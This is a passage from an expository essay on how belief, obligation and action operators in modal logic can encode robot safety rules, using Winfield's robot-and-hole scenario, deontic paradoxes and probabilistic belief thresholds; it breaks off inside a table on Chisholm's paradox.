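# Belief and obligation operators in modal logic for constraining a robot's actions

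## What the operators mean: belief, obligation and action

Modal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that qualify a statement. Applied to the statement "the human is safe", these operators can express that a robot believes it, that it ought to be true, or that it will be true once the robot has moved. Some computer scientists and roboticists use them to write decision rules for robots that work near people. They usually write one formula for what the robot expects an action to do and another for what ought or ought not to happen. A program then discards any action expected to harm someone.

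According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Georg Henrik von Wright began the modern study of knowledge and belief in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it the basis of its present interpretation in 1962. The encyclopedia's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes von Wright as the central early figure in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as well. "Belief" is a technical term here, and a robot believes that a path is clear if its program holds that information and uses it, whether or not the robot has anything like a mind.

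### A robot, a human and a hole

A small scenario by the roboticist Alan Winfield is enough to illustrate every operator. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), an article on a robotics site, he imagines a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot can stand still, turn left, carry straight on or turn right. Standing still and turning left are safe for the robot. Carrying on takes it into the hole, and turning right probably makes it collide with the human, though a collision may be exactly what keeps the human out of the hole. Winfield's rule is short: if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, pick an action that is safe for the robot; if not, pick whichever action is least unsafe for the human. (He and his colleagues also tried the rule on real robots, with a second robot in the human's place.)

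The scenario still works if the robot can only go to its goal, block the human's path or wait. Going and waiting both let the human fall into the hole, and blocking causes a collision. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) scores such outcomes by severity: 0 for an actor that is safe, 4 for one in a collision and 10 for one that falls into the hole.

| Action | What happens to the human | Severity for the human | Severity for the robot |
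|---|---|---|---|
| go | falls into the hole | 10 | 0 |
| wait | falls into the hole | 10 | 0 |
| block | collides with the robot | 4 | 4 |

Winfield's rule selects blocking because 4 is less than 10. This comparison depends only on the order of the numbers. The differences between them also matter when a program adds scores, as the one by Dennis and colleagues does, so three collisions would total 12 and count as worse than one fall. In the formulas below, *fall* stands for "the human falls into the hole" and *collision* for "the robot and the human collide".

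### Possible worlds and belief

Logicians interpret the operators using possible worlds. A possible world is a way things might be, in which every statement of the language is either true or false. Two statements about the human, that she is walking towards the hole and that she has noticed it, can each be true or false, so there are four worlds. If the robot's camera shows her walking towards the hole but gives no clue about whether she has noticed it, two worlds remain compatible with the robot's beliefs. She is walking towards the hole in both, but has noticed it in only one.

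B_r φ, "robot r believes that φ", is true at a world w when φ is true in every world compatible with what r believes at w. Logicians call those worlds accessible from w. The human is walking towards the hole in both accessible worlds, so the robot believes that she is. She has noticed the hole in only one of them, so the robot believes neither that she has noticed it nor that she hasn't. Not believing φ (¬B_r φ) is therefore different from believing that φ is false (B_r ¬φ), and the difference can affect how strict a rule is. A rule that lets the robot carry on unless it believes the human is in danger is much laxer than one that requires it to believe she is safe.

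Many authors use four axioms for belief, together called KD45 after their traditional names. Each axiom except K corresponds to a condition on which worlds are accessible from which.

| Axiom | Formula | Reading | Condition on worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B_r(φ → ψ) → (B_r φ → B_r ψ) | If r believes that φ implies ψ, and believes φ, then r believes ψ. | none |
| D | B_r φ → ¬B_r ¬φ | r never believes both a statement and its negation. | Every world has at least one world accessible from it. |
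| 4 | B_r φ → B_r B_r φ | If r believes something, r believes that it believes it. | If v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w. |
| 5 | ¬B_r φ → B_r ¬B_r φ | If r does not believe something, r believes that it does not. | If v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v. |

These axioms describe an idealised reasoner. K, together with the standard rule that r believes every theorem of the logic, makes r believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and no real program works all of these out. Axiom 5 requires r to have a complete overview of its own information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this axiom quite controversial, though natural for the hyper-rational agents of computer science and game theory.

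The list omits axiom T, K_r φ → φ, which belongs to knowledge: if r knows that φ, then φ is true. T holds when every world is accessible from itself, so that the actual world is always among those the agent has to consider. Belief does not require this. Suppose the human has just turned away from the hole, but the robot's latest camera frame is half a second old. She is walking towards the hole in every world compatible with the robot's beliefs, so the actual world is not one of them. The robot has a false belief, which the logic allows. For Hintikka and many later authors, the failure of T defines the difference between belief and knowledge.

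Knowledge and belief operators interact badly if the robot has both. Suppose we accept axiom 5 for knowledge, axiom D for belief, and the plausible principle that r believes whatever it knows. Suppose also that r believes it knows the path is clear, but does not know this. By axiom 5, r knows that it does not know, so it also believes that it does not know. But by axiom D, it cannot hold that belief together with its original one. The robot can therefore never be wrong in believing that it knows something, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Voorbraak (1993). This is absurd for a machine with fallible sensors, and it is a good reason to write a robot's expectations with the belief operator alone.

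### Obligation and ideal worlds

The obligation operator works the same way, but with a different set of worlds. Oφ, "it ought to be that φ", is true at a world w when φ is true in every ideal world, meaning every world where all the obligations in force at w are met. A statement φ is forbidden when O¬φ is true, which means that φ is true in no ideal world, and permitted otherwise, when φ is true in at least one.

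Standard deontic logic has two characteristic axioms, which is why it also goes by the name KD:

- K: O(φ → ψ) → (O φ → O ψ). If it ought to be that φ implies ψ, and it ought to be that φ, then it ought to be that ψ.
- D: O φ → ¬O¬φ. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Another rule makes every logical truth obligatory, and deontic logicians mostly accept it as a convenience. The axiom T is absent again, this time because agents can violate their obligations.

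Axiom D rests on the assumption that there is always at least one ideal world. If Oφ and O¬φ were both true, φ would have to be both true and false in that world. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, describe the assumption as saying that there is always a world in which all the norms hold. This is a stronger commitment than the matching axiom for belief, because contradictory beliefs are a defect in the believer, whereas duties arguably do sometimes conflict.

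The hole shows how little the assumption delivers in practice. A designer can write both O¬*fall* and O¬*collision* without contradiction, because there is an ideal world in which the human looked where she was going and nobody had to run into anybody. None of the robot's three actions leads to that world. Going and waiting break one obligation and blocking breaks the other, and standard deontic logic has no means of ranking the two breaches. (It also has a family of well-known paradoxes, several of which concern what an agent ought to do once it has broken a duty.)

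Furbach and colleagues applied the logic to a hospital example that Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello devised in 2006. One robot can end a patient's life support, and another can delay the delivery of pain medication. The strictest of four ethical codes contains two obligations, not to end the life support and not to delay the medication. Further formulas grade the four combinations of actions, and the combination in which the robots do neither gets the top grade. When the researchers added the assumption that an outcome below the top grade is permitted, the theorem prover Hyper found a contradiction in about 2.6 seconds. They concluded that only this code guarantees the best outcome. However, the contradiction shows only that the best outcome holds in every ideal world. Whether it comes about in the actual hospital depends on whether the robots comply, because O φ does not imply φ.

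### Two ways to write an action

Neither operator so far represents what the robot does. Logicians have two main ways of adding this, one of which comes from dynamic logic, invented by computer scientists to reason about programs. The outcome operator [a]φ means that φ holds after every possible outcome of action a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* puts this as φ being true in every state that a transition labelled a can reach. The operator ⟨a⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one possible outcome. In the hole example, [wait]*fall* and [block]¬*fall* are both true. If the floor were slippery and the robot sometimes failed to get across in time, [block]¬*fall* would be false, but ⟨block⟩¬*fall* would still be true.

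If an action a is impossible, it has no outcomes, so [a]φ is true for every φ. For example, [block]¬*fall* is trivially true for a robot that cannot block because its wheel is jammed. A careful designer therefore also requires that the action have at least one outcome.

The other operator comes from stit theory, whose name abbreviates "sees to it that". The theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), treats time as a tree in which each moment has one past and many possible futures. A complete path through the tree is a history. An agent's choice narrows the possible histories to a group called a choice cell, which usually contains more than one history, and other agents and chance determine which of them occurs. The formula [r stit]φ is true at a moment on a given history when φ is true at that moment on every history in the same choice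 cell.

Suppose the human also has a choice, between walking on and turning aside. Combined with the robot's three actions, this gives six possibilities, and for simplicity each can be one history. If the robot blocks, the human stays out of the hole whichever she chooses, so [r stit]¬*fall* is true. If the robot waits and she turns aside, ¬*fall* is true but [r stit]¬*fall* is false, because she would have fallen if she had walked on while the robot waited.

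Logicians call this version the Chellas stit. It has the odd consequence that an agent sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, because that holds on every history. The deliberative stit avoids this consequence by also requiring that φ fail on at least one history through the moment.

Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, distinguish stit from dynamic logic by whether a sentence can name the means as well as the result. A stit sentence gives only the result, as in "I bring it about that the computer is on". Dynamic logic can also express the means, as in "I bring it about that the computer is on by pushing the power button". [r stit]φ implies φ, whereas [wait]*fall* can be true when the robot does not wait and nobody falls, so the outcome operator is the natural one for comparing options before a choice. Stit is better suited to a duty that concerns a result and leaves the means open.

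Stit theory keeps its simplicity by assuming that any choice by one agent is compatible with any choice by another. Herzig and colleagues show that, as a result, one agent can see to it that another sees to it that φ only if φ was already settled. Winfield's robot rescued the other robot by triggering its collision avoidance, so that the other robot steered itself away from the hole. We could fairly say that the first robot saw to it that the second saw to it that it turned, but in stit logic this is false unless the turn was going to happen anyway. A designer can still write [r stit]¬*fall*, provided that blocking prevents the fall on every history.

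### Formulas for the robot and formulas about the robot

With these operators the hole example yields a belief formula and an obligation formula:

B_r [wait]*fall*

O¬*fall*

The belief formula means "robot r believes that, however waiting turns out, the human falls into the hole". The obligation formula means "it ought to be that the human does not fall into the hole". A programmer could build both into the robot, with a rule that excludes any action the robot believes leads to something forbidden. The robot's program would then use the formulas each time it chose an action.

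Designers also write formulas that the robot never consults. Dennis and colleagues programmed a consequence engine, a component that simulates each available action, scores the predicted outcomes and passes on only the least harmful actions. Its method is arithmetic: for each action it adds up the severity scores, and it keeps the actions with the lowest total, starting with the humans and then moving on to the robot. To find out whether the engine respected the intended priorities, the researchers wrote a formula about it. They used four abstract actions; adapted to the hole, the formula is

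□((B_r selected(wait) ∧ B_r [wait]*fall*) → (B_r [go]*fall* ∧ B_r [block]*fall*))

where □ means "at every moment of every run of the program". Read aloud: it is always the case that, if the robot believes it has selected waiting and believes that waiting ends in a fall, then it believes that going and blocking end in a fall too. In other words, the program never selects waiting, when it expects waiting to end in a fall, if it has an option that it expects to avoid one. The researchers established their version by model checking, the automatic examination of every possible run.

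The belief operator has a simpler meaning in a check of this kind than in the possible-worlds account. The engine's beliefs are entries in a data structure, such as a record that a certain action ends with the human in the hole, and B_r φ is true if the structure contains an entry for φ. Such a structure does not automatically satisfy KD45. It may contain "the human is beside the hole" and "anyone beside the hole is in danger" but not "the human is in danger", unless a programmer has written the step that adds it.

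## Writing what a robot believes an action will do

At least four formulas can express "the robot believes that this action will harm the human", and they are true in different circumstances. Here *harm* stands for "the human comes to harm", and do(a) for "the robot performs action a".

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| B_r[a]*harm* | Before choosing, r believes that a harms the human however it turns out. |
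| [a]B_r *harm* | However a turns out, r afterwards believes that the human has come to harm. |
| B_r(do(a) → *harm*) | r believes that either it will not perform a or the human will come to harm. |
| B(r, outcome(a, *harm*)) | r's data structure contains an entry linking a to harm. |

### Belief before and belief after

The first two formulas differ only in the order of the operators. Suppose a robot is about to push open a door with a person standing behind it. The robot does not know she is there, so B_r[push]*harm* is false. But the door will hit her and the robot's bumper will register the blow, so [push]B_r *harm* is true. The reverse can also happen. A robot may believe that a human will fall into a hole if it waits, then wait and see the human stop at the edge. B_r[wait]*fall* was true, but [wait]B_r *fall* was false.

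A program can't use [a]B_r *harm* to choose an action, because its truth may depend on facts the robot doesn't have. Forbidding actions that make it true would also work badly, since the robot could comply by turning its camera away. The robot's later beliefs are more useful for checking a whole run of the program. Dennis and colleagues verified in a simulated grid that if the robot believes that a particular human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen into the hole. A robot that failed to notice the fall would still pass this check.

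### Why a belief in an if-then statement fails

B_r(do(a) → *harm*) needs no outcome operator, but it doesn't capture the belief that doing a would cause harm. In ordinary logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. A robot that believes it will not do a therefore believes both do(a) → *harm* and do(a) → ¬*harm*, because both follow logically from that belief.

This formula is informative only about the action that the robot already expects to perform. Suppose the robot at the hole has decided to go to its goal, so it believes that it will neither wait nor block. By the formula, it then believes both that blocking harms the human and that blocking doesn't. A program that discards every action believed harmful would discard blocking just because the robot doesn't plan to block, and one that keeps every action believed harmless would allow waiting, although waiting lets the human fall.

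The outcome operator avoids the problem because [wait]*fall* describes what waiting would lead to, whether or not the robot waits. B_r[wait]*fall* and B_r[wait]¬*fall* can both be true only if the robot has contradictory beliefs or believes that waiting is impossible.

Another repair is to attach the condition to the belief. Conditional belief, B_r^ψ φ, means that r would believe φ on learning ψ. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) count it as true when φ has probability 1 given ψ and the information r already has. Replacing ψ with do(a) gives a belief about what happens if the robot does a. However, the usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it gives no value when the robot is certain that it won't do a. One convention sets the value to 1 in that case, but then the robot believes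 everything on the condition that it does a, which is the same fault as with the if-then statement. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen instead take conditional probability as basic, so a designer can assign sensible values even when the condition has probability 0.

Conditional belief still doesn't separate what an action causes from what it is evidence for. If a robot blocks only when it detects danger, learning that it is blocking is a reason to believe the human is in danger, even though blocking did not cause the danger. B_r[a]*harm* is the cleaner formula for predicting effects.

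### What a stored entry leaves out

The consequence engine of Dennis and colleagues uses the last formula in the table, with the engine as the believer. It stores its simulation results as entries such as outcome(a, human(hole)). A programmer can look up an entry directly, but its meaning depends entirely on the code that writes it. In the grid simulation, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step, yet the simulation recorded a fall for any human standing next to the hole. The entry therefore looked like [a]*fall*, which means that a fall always follows action a, but was closer to ⟨a⟩*fall*, which means that a fall can follow it.

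Missing entries are more dangerous because the engine totals only the outcomes it has stored, so an action with none scores 0, the same as if everyone were safe. If the simulation of one action crashed and returned nothing, the engine would choose that action over one with a known collision. It does not distinguish between having no belief that harm will occur and believing that no harm will occur. The formulas that the researchers checked would not reveal this, because they also refer only to stored outcomes. A designer could prevent it by requiring an explicit entry that the human is safe, or by assigning a high severity to "no result".

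### When the robot is unsure

Suppose again that the robot's camera shows the human walking towards the hole, but not whether she has noticed it. She will stop by herself if she has, but otherwise she will fall unless the robot blocks her. The robot therefore believes neither that going ends in a fall nor that it doesn't. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) has a separate operator for this state, called withholding. A robot r withholds φ when ¬B_r φ and ¬B_r ¬φ are both true.

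Three formulas are easy to confuse here:

- B_r[a]¬*harm*: the robot believes that a is harmless.
- ¬B_r[a]*harm*: the robot does not believe that a is sure to do harm. This is true even of a robot with no information about a.
- B_r⟨a⟩*harm*: the robot believes that a might do harm.

The formula with ⟨a⟩ expresses a definite belief about a risk, such as the belief that the floor is slippery. Ignorance is not enough to make it true. The robot can't rule out that the human has noticed the hole, and if she has, no outcome of going includes a fall, so B_r⟨go⟩*fall* is false. To express that going might end in a fall for all the robot believes, we have to write ¬B_r[go]¬*fall*.

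A designer can base a different rule on each of these distinctions. "Forbid if believed harmful" rules out a when B_r[a]*harm* is true. "Forbid if believed risky" rules it out when B_r⟨a⟩*harm* is true. "Allow only if believed harmless" allows a only when B_r[a]¬*harm* is true. The table shows which actions each rule allows at the hole, assuming that blocking always causes a collision and that on a slippery floor the robot sometimes gets across too late.

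| What counts as harm | What the robot believes | Forbid if believed harmful | Forbid if believed risky | Allow only if believed harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fall | Floor dry; unsure whether she has noticed | go, wait, block | go, wait, block | block |
| fall | Floor slippery; unsure whether she has noticed | go, wait, block | go, wait, block | none |
| fall | Floor slippery; she has not noticed | block | none | none |
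| fall or collision | Floor dry; unsure whether she has noticed | go, wait | go, wait | none |

In the top row, the strict rule makes the robot block, which seems right, while the lenient rules would let it drive on. In the bottom row, the lenient rules rule out blocking, the only action certain to prevent a fall, because only its harm is certain. The strict rule often leaves the robot with no permitted action, so the robot needs a fallback.

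The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with an example of Frank Jackson's that supports the strict rule. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She doesn't believe that B is deadly or that C is, so "forbid if believed harmful" permits both. The strict rule, "allow only if believed harmless", permits only drug A, which is clearly what she should prescribe.

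But the strict rule works here only because we treat drug A as perfectly safe. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that nearly every action has some chance of doing nearly any kind of wrong. An absolute ban therefore forbids almost everything if it applies at any probability above zero, and almost nothing if it applies only at certainty. A possible-worlds model can hide this problem, because the designer decides which worlds are compatible with the robot's beliefs and will usually leave out the far-fetched ones. In effect, the designer has chosen a level of risk to ignore without stating what it is.

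### A hundred small risks

The obvious remedy is to state the level explicitly. In *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, van Eijck and Renne (2014) count an agent as believing φ when it gives φ a probability above a fixed threshold c, which they mostly set at ½ or more. With a threshold of 95%, an agent that believes φ can pay $95 for a bet that returns $100 if φ is true, and expect to profit. If the probability of φ is 99%, the expected profit is $4.

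Suppose a robot will perform 100 actions in a day, each with an independent 99% chance of being harmless. At the 95% threshold, the robot believes each action is harmless. But the probability that all 100 are harmless is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one will probably hurt someone.

The belief axioms nevertheless let the robot conclude that all 100 actions are harmless. Let hₙ stand for "action n is harmless". The robot believes h₁ → (h₂ → (h₁ ∧ h₂)) because it is a logical truth. Since the robot also believes h₁, it believes h₂ → (h₁ ∧ h₂) by axiom K. Since it believes h₂, it believes h₁ ∧ h₂ by the same axiom. Repeating this for the other 98 actions leads it to believe that all 100 are harmless. Yet the probability that even six actions are all harmless is only about 94%, which is below the threshold.

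Van Eijck and Renne prove that axiom K fails when belief is defined as probability above a threshold, for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Their simplest example is a race between three equally good horses. With a threshold of ½, the agent believes of each horse that it will lose, since the probability is ⅔, but does not believe that horses 1 and 2 will both lose, since that probability is only ⅓. The other belief axioms, D, 4 and 5, hold at thresholds of ½ and above.

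Without K, the agent can still draw conclusions from one uncertain belief by using implications that it is certain of. If the robot believes that the human is beside the hole, and is certain that anyone beside the hole is in danger, it believes that she is in danger. But it generally can't combine two uncertain beliefs, such as one from its camera and another from its microphone, without calculating the probability that both are true. Van Eijck and Renne give a complete set of axioms, from which every valid formula is provable, only for a threshold of ½. They leave higher thresholds open, and any sensible threshold for harmlessness would be far higher than ½.

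The 37% figure also assumes that the harms are independent. If a single faulty sensor would cause all the harms together, the chance of a harmless day is 99%. If exactly one of the 100 actions is harmful and the robot can't tell which, the chance is zero. This last case is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) states it with 100 tickets, each of which is practically certain to lose, although one must win. A list of 100 separate beliefs that an action is harmless does not distinguish these cases.

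One possible solution is to treat the whole day as a single action. Dynamic logic has compound actions, where a;b means "do a, then b", so the robot can check whether it believes [a₁;a₂;…;a₁₀₀]¬*harm*. It does not, because the probability of no harm is only 37%. But its permissions then conflict. If the program forbids anything with more than a 1.5% chance of harm, it permits each of two actions that carry a 1% risk but forbids doing both, which carries a 1.99% risk. Huemer regards this as a serious defect of thresholds. He argues that if it is fine to do A whether or not you do B, and fine to do B whether or not you do A, then it should be fine to do both. He gives the example of a court that convicts whenever guilt is probable enough. Each conviction may be acceptable, but over the years the court is virtually certain to punish some innocent people.

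Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, not sums of people. On this view, a robot that imposes a 1% risk on each of 100 people does not have to add the risks together, because no single person faces more than 1%. I find this more convincing for courts than for mass-produced machines, because a manufacturer can predict how many people its machines will hurt.

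The reply does not apply when one person bears every risk. Someone who lives with the robot and is exposed to all 100 actions has about a 63% chance of being hurt.

### Certainty, grades and uncertainty

A designer can reserve the word "belief" for statements with probability 1 instead of using a lower threshold, as Ramírez Abarca and Broersen do. A robot that believes two statements can then safely believe their conjunction, because it also has probability 1. Their example, inspired by the film *The Verdict*, concerns an anaesthetic that kills patients who have recently eaten. A patient's chart wrongly suggests that he has not, and in the model the doctor considers an empty stomach nine times as likely as a full one. She does not believe that he has fasted, because the probability is below 1. But she conditionally believes that he would die if he had eaten, so the logic represents how her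 view would change if someone corrected the chart.

The drawback is that belief no longer distinguishes a 99% chance from a 50% chance. A robot with fallible sensors would not believe that any of its 100 actions was harmless, or that any was harmful, so the strict rule would discard them all and the lenient rule would keep them all. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen avoid this problem by calculating obligations directly from the probabilities, using expected utility.

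Building on the work of the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define five grades of belief, each with its own operator: acceptable (B¹), some presumption in favour (B²), beyond reasonable doubt (B³), evident (B⁴) and certain (B⁵). The grade of a belief depends on how reasonable it is compared with others. Where probabilities exist, the more probable statement is the more reasonable. Where they don't, the system compares how easily the agent can prove each statement, or how little it would have to change its other beliefs to do so. In one example, a detective knows that the owner of a gun committed a murder and that Alice owned the gun some time before. The detective can conclude that Alice did it just by assuming she kept the gun, while concluding that Bob did it requires a more complicated assumption, such as a sale. There is therefore some presumption that Alice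 is guilty.

This makes the system usable where nobody has meaningful numbers, and its grades are easier to explain to a layperson than raw probabilities. But it handles conjunction badly, because a conclusion gets the grade of its weakest premise, however many premises there are. For example, 100 beliefs of grade 2, each that a different action is harmless, yield a belief of grade 2 that all 100 actions are harmless. Yet the probability that at least one does harm is 63%, so by the definition of grade 2 there is also a presumption that at least one does harm.

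The same flaw affects Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's solution to the lottery paradox. The agent believes at grade 5 that some ticket wins and at grade 2 that none does, and a rule prevents it from combining beliefs more than two grades apart. But they also prove that an agent that believes something at one grade believes it at every lower grade. The agent therefore also believes at grade 2 that some ticket wins, and nothing prevents it from combining that with its grade 2 belief that none does. To prevent this, the rule would have to consider only the highest grade at which the agent holds each belief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the system as a work in progress.

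A single probability or grade doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) proposes an ethical logic for artificial agents that uses three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If the robot has good evidence on both sides about whether the human has noticed the hole, its triple might be (0.5, 0.5, 0). If it has no evidence, the triple is (0, 0, 1). A probability of 50% could represent either state. The triples therefore quantify the difference between disbelieving something and merely not believing it.

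How the program uses the uncertainty matters at least as much. In Lerma and Peñaloza's example, an agent distributes water in a drought between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. If the data from one community are very uncertain, the agent may lower that community's priority in proportion. A robot near people that followed this rule would give less weight to a person in its camera's blind spot, just when it ought to be most careful. The proposal also discards actions whose probability of violating an ethical principle is "sufficient high", so it still needs a threshold, and it has no experimental results that would help to set one.

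Fuzzy logic deals with vagueness rather than uncertainty. A robot may know that the human is exactly 1.2 metres from the hole and still have no definite answer to whether she is near it. A fuzzy system might assign 0.7 as the degree to which she is near. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, use such degrees to estimate ethical risk. Experts write if-then rules, each with a certainty factor that measures confidence in the rule. The system applies these rules to the fuzzy inputs and converts the result into a single risk level. Other rules then select an action. Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a kind of graph that they can search for missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules.

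Experts can read and correct fuzzy rules, and the robot's behaviour need not change abruptly when the human crosses an arbitrary line. But a degree of membership is not a probability. In standard fuzzy logic, a conjunction is as true as its least true part, so 100 statements that are each true to degree 0.99 are jointly true to degree 0.99. A designer who treated these degrees as probabilities that actions are harmless would rate a day of 100 actions as safe as a single action, and checking the rules for faults would not reveal the mistake.

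## Writing the duty not to harm and the duty to prevent harm

A robot with accurate beliefs about its actions still needs a formula for the duty. "The robot must not harm people" can be written as a formula in at least three ways, where *harm* again stands for "the human comes to harm".

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| O¬*harm* | It ought to be that the human does not come to harm. |
| O¬[r stit]*harm* | It ought to be that r does not bring the harm about. |
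| O[r stit]¬*harm* | It ought to be that r prevents the harm. |

O¬*harm* mentions no agent, so harm from a lightning strike violates it just as harm from a careless robot does. The two stit formulas correspond to the two halves of the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not harm a human being (O¬[r stit]*harm*), and it may not let one come to harm through inaction (O[r stit]¬*harm*).

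### Both halves of the law at the hole

The table shows whether the robot meets each duty at the hole. The robot can go, wait or block, and the human can walk on or turn aside.

| Robot | Human | O¬*fall* | O¬[r stit]*fall* | O[r stit]¬*fall* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocks | walks on or turns aside | met | met | met |
| goes or waits | walks on | broken | met | broken |
| goes or waits | turns aside | met | met | broken |

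A robot that waits while she falls has not brought about the fall, because she could have turned aside, but the robot has failed to prevent it. If she does turn aside, the robot has still broken its duty of prevention, since its own choice did nothing to keep her safe.

This case fits the ordinary difference between doing harm and allowing it, but the stit operator distinguishes guaranteed results from unguaranteed ones, not acts from omissions. Suppose she hasn't noticed the hole and is certain to walk on. She then falls on every history in which the robot waits, so [r stit]*fall* is true and the robot has brought about the fall by standing still. Whenever the robot's choice alone determines the result, ¬[r stit]*harm* and [r stit]¬*harm* are equivalent, and the two halves of the law become a single duty.

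This also makes the duty not to bring about harm weak. A robot that speeds through a crowd does not see to it that anyone is hurt, as long as everyone might jump clear. To rule out such driving, a designer needs the duty to prevent harm or a formula about risk.

The duty of prevention is the strongest of the three. If the robot prevents harm, there is no harm, and if there is no harm, the robot has not brought any about. By axiom K and the rule that logical truths are obligatory, O[r stit]¬*harm* therefore implies O¬*harm*, which implies O¬[r stit]*harm*. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) sketches both halves of the first law in one line of this strong form: if a state of affairs would injure a human, every robot ought to see to it that it does not obtain. Taken literally, this makes every robot responsible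 for preventing every injury to a human. It is also impossible to satisfy on a slippery floor, where no action guarantees that the human stays out of the hole. A usable version would apply only to injuries the robot can prevent.

### What ought to be and what the robot ought to do

Bringsjord and colleagues write their formula with a special operator, read as "r ought to see to it that φ". They stress that this does not mean "it ought to be that r sees to it that φ".

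The example of the hole shows why the difference matters. Suppose the designer already requires that there be no fall and no collision, and adds an obligation to reach the goal. In every ideal world, the human then turns aside and the robot drives to its goal, so it ought to be that the robot goes. But the robot can't make her turn aside, and if she walks on, it lets her fall by going. What the robot ought to do is block her path. In ideal worlds, everyone else behaves ideally too, so these worlds are a poor guide for a robot among people who make mistakes. Bringsjord and colleagues use an operator from the philosopher John Horty, whose logic ranks the agent's available choices instead of whole histories.

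A designer can also attach duties directly to actions. *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) describes a version by the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer that uses the outcome operator. Let V stand for "a violation has occurred". Action a is forbidden when [a]V is true, permitted when it is not forbidden, and obligatory when not doing a is forbidden. These definitions are lenient. An action that causes a violation in nine outcomes out of ten is still permitted, because [a]V requires a violation in all of them.

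### Ross's paradox: rescue or harm

Let *rescue* stand for "the robot rescues the human". In standard deontic logic, a duty to rescue her implies a duty to rescue or harm her:

1. *rescue* → (*rescue* ∨ *harm*) is a logical truth.
2. O(*rescue* → (*rescue* ∨ *harm*)), because every logical truth is obligatory.
3. O *rescue* → O(*rescue* ∨ *harm*), by axiom K.
4. So if O *rescue* is true, O(*rescue* ∨ *harm*) is true as well.

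The Danish philosopher Alf Ross published the original version of Ross's paradox in 1941. In his example, an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it.

The usual defence is that the derived obligation does not cancel the original one, since a robot that harms the human satisfies O(*rescue* ∨ *harm*) but still breaks O *rescue*. This is correct, and it is enough for a program that checks every action against all the obligations. But a program that treats each derived obligation as a separate task, and looks for an easy way to complete it, could complete this one by harming the human.

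Claßen and Delgrande prevent the derivation by changing the definition of obligation so that a course of action is obligatory only if it covers all of the best available outcomes and no others. "Post or burn" is not obligatory because it includes burning, which is not among the best outcomes. But if the best option is to block the human gently, then "block her gently" is obligatory and "block her" is not, because the robot could also block her roughly. Most people would say that a robot that ought to block her gently ought to block her.

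### Two people and one rescue

Suppose Ann and Bob are both in danger and the robot has time to save only one. The designer has written O *ann* and O *bob*, meaning that each ought to be saved. These are consistent, just as O¬*fall* and O¬*collision* are, because there is an ideal world in which the robot arrived earlier and could save both. They become inconsistent if the designer adds that the robot cannot save both in any world, including the ideal ones. Saving Ann then implies not saving Bob, so O *ann* yields O¬*bob*, which together with O *bob* contradicts axiom D. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the program can prove any obligation, including one to harm a bystander.

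The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that O *bob* and O¬*bob* together make everything obligatory even without axiom D, which some philosophers who accept that duties can conflict might drop. No world can satisfy both obligations, so there are no ideal worlds, and any statement is trivially true in every ideal world.

A more careful repair lets the program combine two obligations only if the robot could satisfy both. This fails because of the step in Ross's paradox. Let *harm* now stand for harm to the bystander:

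1. O *bob* yields O(*bob* ∨ *harm*).
2. "Bob is saved or the bystander is harmed" is compatible with "Bob is not saved", so the program may combine O(*bob* ∨ *harm*) with O¬*bob*.
3. The combination is O((*bob* ∨ *harm*) ∧ ¬*bob*), which yields O *harm*.

Logicians call this van Fraassen's paradox. It shows that a conflict between two other duties can turn Ross's odd disjunction into a duty to harm.

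### Chisholm's paradox: an alarm after a collision

Even a robot with no conflicting duties can run into a contradiction once it has broken one. Consider four statements:

- The robot ought not to collide with anyone.
- It ought to be that if the robot does not collide, it does not sound its alarm.
- If the robot collides, it ought to sound its alarm.
- The robot collides.

These statements are clearly compatible, and none follows from the others. Roderick Chisholm published a set with this structure in 1963. The duty to sound the alarm after a collision is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when another duty has been or will be broken.

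*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) compares three ways of writing such a set, using theft and punishment as the example. The table adapts them to the robot, with c for "the robot collides" and a for "the alarm sounds". All three versions also include O¬c and c.

| No collision, no alarm | Collision, alarm | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬c → ¬a) | c → O a | contradiction |
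| O(¬c → ¬a) | O(c → a) | The robot ought to stay silent, although it has collided. |
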